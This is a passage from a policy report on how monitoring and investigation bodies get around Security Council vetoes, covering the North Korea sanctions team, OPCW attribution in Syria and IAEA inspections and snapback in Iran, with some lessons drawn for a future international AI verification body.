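An annex to the labour report lists actions that the team attributes to its earlier work, and Greig describes several, all concerning IT workers. Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering the workers' earnings. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents and investigated two other people. Laos set up a national committee to investigate the scheme and apply the UN rules. In March 2026 the United States sanctioned companies and individuals in Laos and Vietnam that the team had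 identified.

Soon after the team's first meeting, 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* predicted that neutral governments would tend to ignore the team's requests, to avoid both the cost and the appearance of siding with the West. It predicted that multinational companies would be more receptive because they fear losing access to Western banks. Argentina, Pakistan and Laos did more than that forecast implied, although they might have done the same if Washington had asked them privately.

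In October 2026, the United States, Australia and the European Union imposed the largest set of sanctions, over North Korea's overseas workers, hacking and military dealings with Russia. The EU adopted its measures together with almost 1,600 new listings aimed at Russia's arms industry, according to EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings*. In Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026), the eleven members and the EU said the sanctions built on the team's reports.

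They have an obvious interest in saying so. The United States, Australia and four EU countries belong to the team, and members supplied much of the evidence. They could have imposed the same sanctions without publishing anything. Publication added a public justification, and details that governments and banks without their own intelligence could use. None of the sanctions needed a Security Council vote.

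### What the team gave up

The team's main advantage over the panel is that neither Moscow nor Beijing can remove a finding or delay a report. But it has not produced more reports. The UN panel published 20 between 2010 and 2024, and its midterm and final reports covered the whole sanctions regime. The team published three in its first two years, each on one subject, with almost eleven months between the second and third. None of them is mainly about the coal trade, which appears to have grown quickly. The team can publish a report as soon as it is finished, but the government officials on it still need time to agree on what to write.

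The team also lacks the panel's authority to write to governments in the Security Council's name. This loss is smaller than it sounds, since many UN members ignored the panel's letters. But those members were neglecting a body that the whole Council had created, whereas a government that ignores the team is turning down eleven other governments.

The team's lack of an internal opponent may be a more serious problem, and 38 North questions whether it will be as rigorous as the panel without one. Nobody on the team has a strong motive to challenge a weak claim about Russia. A Russian expert would surely have asked how one government arrived at its figure of nine million rounds.

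Outside reviewers can do part of that job. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* calls the second report one of the most detailed accounts of North Korea's cyber operations, but makes two main criticisms. The first is that the report treats IT workers as a branch of the hacking programme, although many may simply be earning money. The second is that it gives many separate examples of money laundering without showing how they connect, which leaves poorer countries to work out for themselves where to intervene. Such criticism can improve the next report, but it arrives after publication, and outside reviewers cannot inspect the intelligence behind a claim.

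Members' own interests could also lead them to soften findings. Many trade heavily with China and might want to avoid retaliation. 38 North worried that the United States would go easy on Russia while trying to arrange a ceasefire in Ukraine. The published reports show little sign of such leniency. The team chose Russia's arms purchases as its first subject, and its next two reports contain serious allegations about China. But the reports cannot rule leniency out, because any findings that members agreed to drop would not be public.

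The team depends heavily on the United States, which was still publishing with it and imposing sanctions in October 2026. The United States could stop doing so without any vote. During his first term President Trump blocked some new American sanctions on North Korea, and 38 North had warned that his hopes for a deal with Kim Jong Un could leave the team without strong leadership. If the United States left, the other ten members could carry on, but they would lose a major source of intelligence and the member whose penalties banks fear most.

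A group of willing states that monitored AI would depend on the United States even more than the North Korea team does. The United States could offer the group the most intelligence, but it also has most of the world's AI computing power, so the group would have to investigate its most important member. The North Korea team has never had to do this, because its main targets are all outside the team.

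### Is the team legitimate?

North Korea has rejected the team since its first days, when its foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called it "utterly unlawful and illegitimate". JURIST's *North Korea condemns formation of US-led sanctions monitoring team* (2024) reports that she relied on Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs. The legal argument is weak because the article restricts the UN itself and makes an exception for enforcement measures that the Security Council orders. China and Russia both voted for the sanctions that the team monitors, and nothing in the Charter stops governments from publishing what they know about breaches.

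Later statements have mostly repeated the charge in stronger language. North Korea called the team a "bogus group" after its first report, according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia* (2025). In January 2026 the members planned to present their second report at UN headquarters. North Korea's mission there replied that they had "recklessly formed" the team outside the UN system and that the cyber allegations were invented, according to Kim's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. After the labour report, North Korea called the team a "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (2026).

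Russia questions whether there is anything worth monitoring. According to Financial News (2026), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the Security Council's 30 April 2026 meeting on North Korea an abuse of the Council's resolutions. He argued that North Korea's breaches had nothing to do with international peace and security, and he asked for the sanctions to be eased. China shares part of this view. Security Council Report says both countries blame the United States and its allies for the tension and have argued for lighter sanctions on humanitarian grounds. 38 North had expected both to dismiss the team as an illegitimate tool of Western interests. Russia had already made that charge against the UN panel while a Russian national sat on it.

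Doubts from less hostile governments probably matter more, since the team needs their help. According to Security Council Report, some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a Council-mandated body. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) warns that other countries may disregard the findings for this reason, and that Western penalties based on them could feed resentment. It recommends a broad coalition with developing countries, whose territory sanctioned states often exploit. After two years of invitations to other countries, the team still consists of the United States and ten of its rich allies or partners.

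The members would prefer a UN body. They asked the Council to restore the panel with its old strength and structure, both in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025) and in the statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). That would bring back the Russian and Chinese experts and their power to block findings. The request may be partly for show, since Russia would have to agree, but it still suggests that the members value the UN's name highly. Some journalists mistakenly link the team to the UN. Greig's headline refers to a "UN report", and TRT World called the team "UN-led".

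### Has North Korea changed its behaviour?

The team's output is easy to document, but there is much less evidence that it has changed what North Korea or its partners do. In January 2026 the US State Department said that North Korea had stolen another \$400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months since the second report, bringing the total for 2025 above \$2 billion (O'Kane 2026, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*). That \$400 million is more than the team had counted in the previous nine months, excluding the Bybit theft. A few large thefts dominate these totals, so one bad quarter does not prove that the report had no effect, but there is no sign of deterrence either.

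Military cooperation continued as well. The team had counted roughly 14,000 North Korean soldiers sent to Russia by March 2025. Security Council Report cites a South Korean research institute's estimate of 21,000 by December. The figures come from different sources, and some of the later troops may have left before the first report appeared.

China became stricter with North Korean IT workers, but probably not because of the team's reports. Greig describes tighter surveillance after several espionage cases, including the reported arrest in April 2025 of a worker accused of stealing Chinese military secrets. IT workers were having trouble entering China by July 2025, three months before the team published its findings about them. China seems to have been protecting its own secrets. About 10,000 new North Korean labourers still arrived there over roughly the same period.

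North Korea said in October 2026 that sanctions would "never work", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). It would say that whether or not they were hurting, so the conduct of the fifteen or more Chinese banks would be better evidence. SWIFT cut off North Korean banks in 2017 after the UN panel exposed SWIFT's dealings with them, but none of the actions that Greig lists involves a Chinese bank doing the same.

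## Chemical weapons in Syria: an investigation ended and then rebuilt

In November 2017, Russia closed the UN's inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria. Its opponents could turn to the OPCW, which they already belonged to and where every member has one vote and none has a veto. The states that wanted to keep watching North Korea, by contrast, had to create a new group.

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no authority to say who. Russia ended the separate investigation into who was responsible, and other states then rebuilt it.

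### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

The Security Council first gave that job to the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. The Council created it unanimously in August 2015, with Russia voting in favor. *Resolution 2235 (2015)* gave it a one-year mandate, which the Council could extend, and required Syria to let the investigators reach any place, person or material that they had reasonable grounds to examine.

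By October 2016 the investigators had studied nine attacks and named a culprit in four, according to a UN summary of their fourth report. They found that Syrian government helicopters had dropped chlorine on Talmenes in 2014 and on Sarmin and Qmenas in 2015. They blamed the Islamic State group (ISIL) for a sulfur mustard attack at Marea in 2015.

The Council then took so long to renew the Mechanism's mandate that it could not operate for six months and lost many experienced staff, as Uruguay's ambassador later recalled in a UN meeting record. A permanent member can therefore damage an investigation just by letting its mandate come close to expiring.

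The most important case was the release of sarin, a nerve agent, in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed about 100 people and affected another 200. The UN's *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria* records how Edmond Mulet, who led the Mechanism, explained its reasoning to the Council that November. Experts thought a fast-moving aerial bomb had most likely made the crater from which the gas spread. Syrian aircraft had been close to the town at the time. Laboratory tests found chemical markers suggesting that the sarin was very likely made from the same precursor as Syria's original stockpile.

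The investigators considered eight explanations for the attack, including that somebody had staged it to incriminate the government, and found no proof of staging. They held Syria responsible, but they could not determine what type of aircraft had dropped the bomb or whether it had taken off from the Shayrat air base, and they named no individuals.

In the same report, the Mechanism blamed ISIL for a mustard attack at Umm Hawsh in 2016. The shells could travel only one or two kilometres and had come from the side of the village where ISIL was fighting. Over its two years, the Mechanism named a culprit in six of eleven cases, blaming the Syrian government for four and ISIL for two.

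Russia objected mainly to how the investigators had worked. Its delegate complained that they had never visited Khan Shaykhun, had relied on samples without a secure chain of custody, and had trusted witnesses from groups such as the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in opposition areas. They had gone to the air base but had not tested it for sarin. Russia also argued that someone else could have produced the same chemical to frame Damascus, and that such a finding should not use a phrase like "most likely". Syria's delegate had counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely".

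The investigators had answers to several of these points. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) explains that a listed terrorist group controlled Khan Shaykhun, that somebody had filled the crater with concrete, and that a visit could have endangered witnesses. Mulet told the Council that the air base covers about ten square kilometres and that nobody had told his team where to look. His reply is the least satisfying of these, because a positive sample would have been strong evidence that the base had held sarin. Sampling was probably worth trying, even though a clean result would have proved very little.

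The complaint about cautious wording is much weaker, because the investigators could not inspect the crater and had good reason to state their uncertainty. Kazakhstan and Ethiopia also had doubts about the report, as Russia did. Kazakhstan found the conclusion about Syrian aircraft unconvincing, and Ethiopia was troubled by irregularities that the report acknowledged, but both still wanted the Council to renew the mandate.

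### Three vetoes in four weeks

Russia first vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out. Its ambassador, Nebenzia, said the Council should read the report before deciding whether to renew the mandate. The request was reasonable on its face, since the mandate had three more weeks to run. China abstained and said that members who wanted longer talks should have had them.

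On 16 November, after the published report had blamed Syria, Russia vetoed an American proposal to extend the investigation by a year. Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that a rival text Russia supported received four of the nine votes it needed. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow for negotiations. Twelve members voted for it, according to the Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017), but Russia vetoed that too. If Russia had mainly wanted better methods, another month would have given it time to bargain for them.

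The mandate expired that day. The Fact-Finding Mission, which belonged to the OPCW, continued its work. After the chlorine attacks at Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma in April, its experts could investigate what had happened but still had no mandate to name the attacker.

### Moving the job to the OPCW

In May 2018 the United Kingdom and several allies asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, in which all members vote. More than 64 countries, about a third of the membership, supported the request (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

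On 27 June the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to make the OPCW's own staff responsible for attribution. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* lists Russia, China, India, Iran and South Africa among the opponents and records 26 abstentions. Such decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and the British proposal won 77%. If abstentions had counted, its share would have been 62% and it would have failed. Anyone writing the voting rules for an AI body should consider how abstentions are counted, because many governments will prefer not to take sides between great powers.

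The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, requires the staff to identify who carried out the attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed but the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reported on. It also lets any member that is investigating a chemical attack on its own territory ask the OPCW for help finding out who did it.

Russia called the decision illegitimate. The head of its delegation argued in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018) that the convention gives no part of the OPCW the task of attribution, so members could add it only by amending the treaty. He also argued that attribution is an element of coercion against states, and that only the Security Council may order such coercion.

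The first argument has some force, because none of the articles that the decision's sponsors relied on mentions naming a perpetrator, at least as the decision summarises them. Those articles let the Conference decide any matter within the scope of the convention, require it to review compliance, and oblige the staff to report doubts about compliance that they cannot resolve. But it is hard to review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons without asking who used them, so the sponsors' reading seems more natural.

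Whether an amendment was needed also mattered in practice, because an amendment to the convention fails if a single member votes against it at the amendment conference. If Russia's reading had prevailed, Syria could have blocked an investigation into who was gassing Syrian towns.

Kalamanov's second argument is less persuasive, because naming a culprit doesn't coerce anyone. The new team cannot impose a penalty, convict a person or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. It reports facts, and the OPCW's members and the courts decide what to do about them. The founders of an AI body could avoid most of this dispute by authorizing attribution in the original treaty.

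### What the new team found

The OPCW's new unit, the Investigation and Identification Team, began work in June 2019, about nineteen months after the Mechanism closed, and had published five reports by January 2026.

| Report | Attack | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 (sarin and chlorine) | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |
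| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 (sulfur mustard) | ISIL |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 (chlorine) | Syrian air force |

The team identified the aircraft in one of the Ltamenah attacks as a Su-22 of the 50th Brigade, flying from Shayrat (quoted in Al-Bab, 2020). The Douma attack killed 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

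The fifth report (OPCW, 2026) shows how much investigators can do from a distance. They studied a helicopter attack that had injured 35 named people in a valley at Kafr Zeita. The OPCW had stored the chlorine cylinder since April 2017, so experts could still examine its corrosion and dents. The team collected 53 witness statements, had laboratories analyse samples, and simulated more than 40,000 paths the cylinder could have taken to where it came to rest. It also tested the theory that opponents of the government had planted an old cylinder there. It concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack, a standard of proof well short of certainty.

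An AI investigator would rarely have physical evidence like that cylinder. A forbidden training run leaves no visible marks on the chips, and their owner can erase the records, so an AI verification body would have to arrange for evidence to be stored before any dispute began.

The OPCW acted on the reports. In July 2020 its 41-member Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to approve a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, according to the arms control blog The Trench. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights under the convention, a modest penalty for gassing civilians but one that Russia could not veto.

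### The General Assembly's evidence archive

The UN General Assembly had already found a different way around the Security Council before the Mechanism closed. On 21 December 2016 it voted by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), an archive of evidence about crimes committed in Syria since March 2011. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* (2024) attributes the Assembly's decision to the Council's repeated failure to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court.

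The Assembly could do this because Article 22 of the UN Charter lets it set up subsidiary organs, as Article 29 does for the Council, and no state has a veto in the Assembly. But it cannot give a body more powers than the Assembly itself has. Outside the UN's internal affairs, it can mostly only make recommendations, so it could call on governments to cooperate with the archive but not order them to.

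The archive therefore cannot put anyone on trial or force a government to hand over documents. Its staff collect, preserve and analyse evidence of all serious crimes in the war, not only chemical attacks, and prepare files for courts that have jurisdiction. The Assembly had authority over the UN's own offices, and it told them to share what they held. The OPCW's 2018 decision requires the attribution team to pass its evidence to the archive, so that prosecutors can use the team's work even if the team is shut down.

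The archive's funding was insecure at first because the Assembly had decided to rely on voluntary contributions. According to an early appeal published by Syrian Memory, the archive needed \$4–6 million immediately and about \$13 million a year, and uncertain funding made it hard to plan or appoint leaders. In December 2019 the Assembly moved the archive to the UN's regular budget, according to the IIIM's *Founding Documents*.

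Russia has tried repeatedly to reverse this. One proposal to stop the funding won the support of only 19 of the Assembly's 193 members, according to Jusoor's *UN Renews Budget for Enquiry on Atrocities in Syria*. Regular budget funding at least protects a body from the loss of a few donors.

### The price of going around the veto

The greatest loss was access to Syria. The Assad government had cooperated with the Joint Investigative Mechanism to some degree, accepting a liaison officer in Damascus and letting technical teams visit Shayrat. It never let the OPCW's attribution team into the country, although Syria belonged to the convention, whose members have a duty to cooperate with OPCW staff. In June 2024 the team wrote to the government asking for information about Kafr Zeita and offering to meet anywhere, but it never obtained concrete evidence for the government's version of events.

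Opponents of the 2018 vote also opposed the 2019 budget, which included the new work. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5 for the budget, with 8 abstentions, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all its members. An abstention in the Council therefore has the same effect as a vote against, unlike in the full Conference. In November the Conference rejected three amendments from Russia and Iran and passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. It also voted down a proposal from Russia and China for a working group to review how the OPCW was carrying out the June decision.

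The OPCW used to settle most matters by consensus, but that practice weakened. Sanders-Zakre (2018) reported in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* that members ended their 2018 review conference without an agreed final document because of disputes over Syria and attribution. Some of the hostility predated the vote. In April 2018, two months before it, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military intelligence preparing to break into the OPCW's networks from a site near its headquarters.

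The dispute over Douma did the most harm to the OPCW's reputation. From 2019, leaked documents showed that some of its staff disagreed with the Fact-Finding Mission's final report. According to one engineering assessment, somebody had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand, which would point to the opposition. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, which presents the critics' side, describes a June 2018 meeting at which German toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. According to that account, the final report leaves the meeting out of its timeline, and the OPCW has never explained why. Brendan Whelan, an inspector who had attended, later asked colleagues to help him raise the matter.

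The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the report. In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, he said that the two former inspectors behind the dispute had incomplete knowledge of the investigation and would not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

The attribution team gave a better answer in 2023, when it examined Douma again with different experts, including another toxicologist, and found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. Critics replied that it had not named the new toxicologist. The new work makes the original finding more credible. But if the critics describe the episode correctly, it does not explain why the first toxicologists' opinion was missing. Publishing that opinion in 2019, with reasons for rejecting it, would probably have done the OPCW less harm than the leak did.

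### After Assad

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's director-general met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus, and brought a member of the attribution team into the country for the first time. Al-Sharaa promised full access. In September 2025 Syrian officials gave the team original documents about the Kafr Zeita attack. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

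Even then, the team could not reach Kafr Zeita because of security and logistical problems. It judged that a visit nine years after the attack would have added little anyway. Access this late helps much less in identifying who carried out an attack than in finding hidden stocks, which may still be in place.

Since 2014, the OPCW had been unable to confirm that Assad's government had declared all its chemical weapons. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at sites in the north and centre of the country, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Some were rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs under OPCW observation, the first such destruction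 since 2014, Al-Monitor reported in *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). By October the new government had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to Syria's state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

These discoveries prove that Assad's government hid weapons from the OPCW, and they make the earlier attributions more believable. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, an advocacy group that has supplied evidence to the attribution team, argues that a chemical and types of bomb recovered from the sites match those used at Ghouta and Ltamenah. The finds do not prove who carried out each attack, and Russia has not changed its position. In June 2026 its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself".

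This access came from a change of government after a civil war, not from anything the OPCW did. But its team was still working when the government changed, with stored evidence and a list of unanswered questions, which it sent to the new authorities in May 2025. If members had accepted the 2017 veto as final, the new Syrian government would have had no attribution team to cooperate with. Although the designers of an AI body cannot plan on a friendlier government in Washington or Beijing, they can make sure the body and its evidence last long enough to benefit from one.

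### The inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a strong tool for dealing with a state that hides weapons, the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. A great power with a few allies could not gather that many votes.

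Yet no member had ever requested a challenge inspection when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the idea "uncharted territory", and none appears to have requested one since. For years, the United States accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not ask for an inspection.

Governments seldom explain why they haven't requested an inspection, so the reasons must partly be inferred. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and perhaps how it knows it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the suspect can present the result as proof of innocence. That risk is serious because the accused state may keep inspectors out of the site for up to four and a half days after they land, and may then shield sensitive areas from view. It can also retaliate by requesting an inspection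 of the accuser. Each year without a request also makes the first one more hostile.

In Syria, a challenge inspection might also have achieved little. Such an inspection looks for a breach at a particular place, and a visit to an air base would not necessarily show who had bombed a rebel-held town. From 2013, the OPCW also had special rights to inspect Syrian sites that other members identified as part of the weapons programme. If the Syrian government was willing to obstruct those inspections, it would probably have obstructed a challenge inspection as well. The accuser would then have had to take the refusal to the OPCW's members and, for anything stronger than suspended rights, to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

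The Chemical Weapons Convention protects challenge inspections against a veto, but one government must still make the accusation. An AI treaty that relied on the same procedure would probably need some inspections to start automatically.

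## Nuclear inspectors in Iran and the snapback rule

The OPCW's members could vote to investigate Assad's government, but they could not force Syria to let investigators in. The IAEA has the same problem in Iran, with more at stake. No permanent member of the Security Council can close the agency or veto its findings, and in September 2026 its board reported Iran to the Council over Russian and Chinese objections. By then the agency had been unable to check Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium for more than a year.

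Iran is also where the Security Council tried hardest to write a rule that a veto could not defeat. Under that rule, known as snapback, UN sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025. Most of the Council considers the sanctions back in force, but Russia and China do not.

### What the agency can do

The IAEA has operated under its own statute since 1957, so nobody has to renew its mandate. A board of 35 member states takes most decisions by simple majority. The permanent members of the Security Council normally sit on the board, but each has one vote and no veto.

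The right to inspect a country comes from an agreement with that country. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access. Iran agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to apply this protocol, as Lithuania's delegate noted in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

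The NPT treats the five permanent members differently because it recognises them as nuclear-armed states. They let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. The agency therefore has little experience of inspecting a great power against its will, which an AI agency modelled on it might have to do.

When the board finds a breach, it can call on the state to remedy it, but it cannot force entry into a building. If it refers the case to the Security Council, the veto applies again.

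### How snapback works

In 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Council agreed to lift sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Under the Council's ordinary rules, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore those sanctions, even if Iran broke the deal.

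The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* avoids this by changing the question on which the Council votes:

1. A state that belongs to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another. The JCPOA has its own dispute procedure, lasting up to 35 days, for use before this step.
2. The notice starts a thirty-day clock.
3. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president has to propose one.
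4. The Council votes on that resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto to pass.
5. If it does not pass, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

If fourteen members of the Security Council want to punish Iran and Russia does not, Russia can veto an ordinary sanctions resolution. Under snapback, Russia needs eight other members to vote with it to continue sanctions relief. Even then, the United States, Britain or France can veto the resolution and bring the sanctions back, so the veto helps Iran's accusers instead of protecting Iran. Galbraith's "reverse veto" lets a permanent member keep existing sanctions in place, and snapback extends that power to sanctions the Council has already lifted.

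Russia and China both voted for the snapback rule in July 2015, when the resolution passed unanimously. Vitaly Churkin, then Russia's ambassador, praised its "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements. If nobody had restored the sanctions by 18 October 2025, the resolution would expire and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. This ten-year limit probably made losing the veto easier to accept.

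The rule gives an accuser a great deal of power. A participant can start the process if it believes Iran is in breach, without a finding from the IAEA. It can also call off the process within the thirty days by telling the Council that the problem has been solved, so the thirty days also serve as a deadline for bargaining. But an accuser that lets the deadline pass may lose the deal altogether. The resolution records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

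A state that leaves the deal loses the power to trigger snapback. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and tried to trigger it in August 2020. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). After that, the United States had to rely on its European allies to trigger snapback.

Snapback also requires earlier penalties that can be restored. The Council had sanctioned Iran for years before the deal, so negotiators only had to decide how to revive those measures. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let the Council adopt sanctions against either of them in advance. In an AI agreement, the suspended penalties would more plausibly be national ones, such as export controls that one side had lifted as its part of the bargain.

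### The notice and the votes

After the United States withdrew, Iran gradually stopped observing the deal's limits. It enriched uranium to 60% purity, far above the permitted 3.67% and close to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The board complained that Iran had not cooperated with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful.

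Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. Israel must have planned an operation of that size long before the board voted, so the finding probably did not cause it. But the timing made it easy for Iran to treat the inspectors as part of the attack. Later that month Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, on the grounds that the agency had not condemned the strikes.

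The three European governments said they would postpone snapback if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They said Iran did not accept the offer. On 28 August they sent their notice to the Council, accusing Iran of holding more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit. Security Council Report noted that acting by the end of August would complete the process before Russia took over the Council presidency in October.

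Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September about how inspections might resume. They did not publish it, but it reportedly required Iran to report on its highly enriched uranium, after which the two sides would negotiate new inspection arrangements. It set no deadlines, and the Europeans could not have checked Iran's compliance before their thirty days ended.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. South Korea had proposed the text because it held the presidency and the 2015 resolution required the president to do so. The proposal needed nine votes and received four, so it failed without a veto.

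A week later the Council rejected a proposal, first put forward by Russia and China in August, to extend the 2015 resolution by six months to allow more time for talks. Every member voted as it had on 19 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). France's delegate said Iran had not taken the concrete steps his government had asked for, including being open about where it was keeping 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (midnight GMT). They prohibit Iran from enriching uranium and restrict its arms trade, finance and shipping.

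### Did the sanctions really return?

Russia's delegate had already told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran argued that the three European states had broken their commitments under the deal and so had lost the right to use the rule. Russia and China agreed, and Russia added that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. If the Europeans' notice was invalid, the 2015 resolution expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025 and the Council has no Iran sanctions left to monitor.

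France, Germany and Britain have the better case on the resolution's text. It requires a notice from a state that belongs to the deal, and the three never left. It only "encourages" members to settle disputes through the deal's own procedures. It also cancels the October 2025 expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The Council treated the notice as valid, since its president put forward the draft that the rule required and all fifteen members voted on it.

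Russia's point about the dispute procedure has some merit, but it is a weak reason to ignore a Council decision. The JCPOA does require that procedure before referral to the Council, and the Europeans had begun it in January 2020 and then suspended it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports France as saying that the UN Secretary-General has acknowledged the return of the sanctions. In June 2026, Britain told the Security Council that six earlier resolutions were back in force.

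Governments that share the European view now apply the sanctions. Russia and China say they are not bound by them, and nobody on the Council can make them comply. The snapback rule could stop them from vetoing the sanctions, but it provided no way to deal with two permanent members that denied the sanctions existed.

### A committee without a chair and a panel without experts

The returning resolutions also revived the Council's Iran sanctions committee, which diplomats call the 1737 committee, and its panel of experts. For the next year, most Council members considered both bodies to exist in law, but neither worked properly.

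The committee decides by consensus, and two of its fifteen members, China and Russia, say it does not exist. In April 2026 they rejected the experts the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel and opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In May China held the Council's presidency and declined to circulate a report on the committee's work. Colombia circulated the report after taking over the presidency in June.

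The quarrel also left the North Korea committee without a chair in 2026. Council members treat the chairs of all their committees and working groups as a single package. Russia and China would not accept a package that included the Iran committee, and the United States, Britain and France insisted on including it. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Colombia proposed appointing the Iran chair separately, before the rest. The three Western members conceded this, but China and Russia objected because the Iran committee would have had to meet to make the appointment.

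In August the Council's ten elected members and the five due to join them called the delay in appointing committee chairs the longest in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). The Council's rotating presidents did the missing chairs' most urgent work, but sanctions committees on other countries could no longer hear from their own experts between reports. An AI committee under the Council could also be left without a chair because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

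Russia and China could not veto a Council briefing on the Iran committee, because the veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda. On 12 March 2026 the United States, as Council president, called a meeting for the briefing. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and the briefing went ahead.

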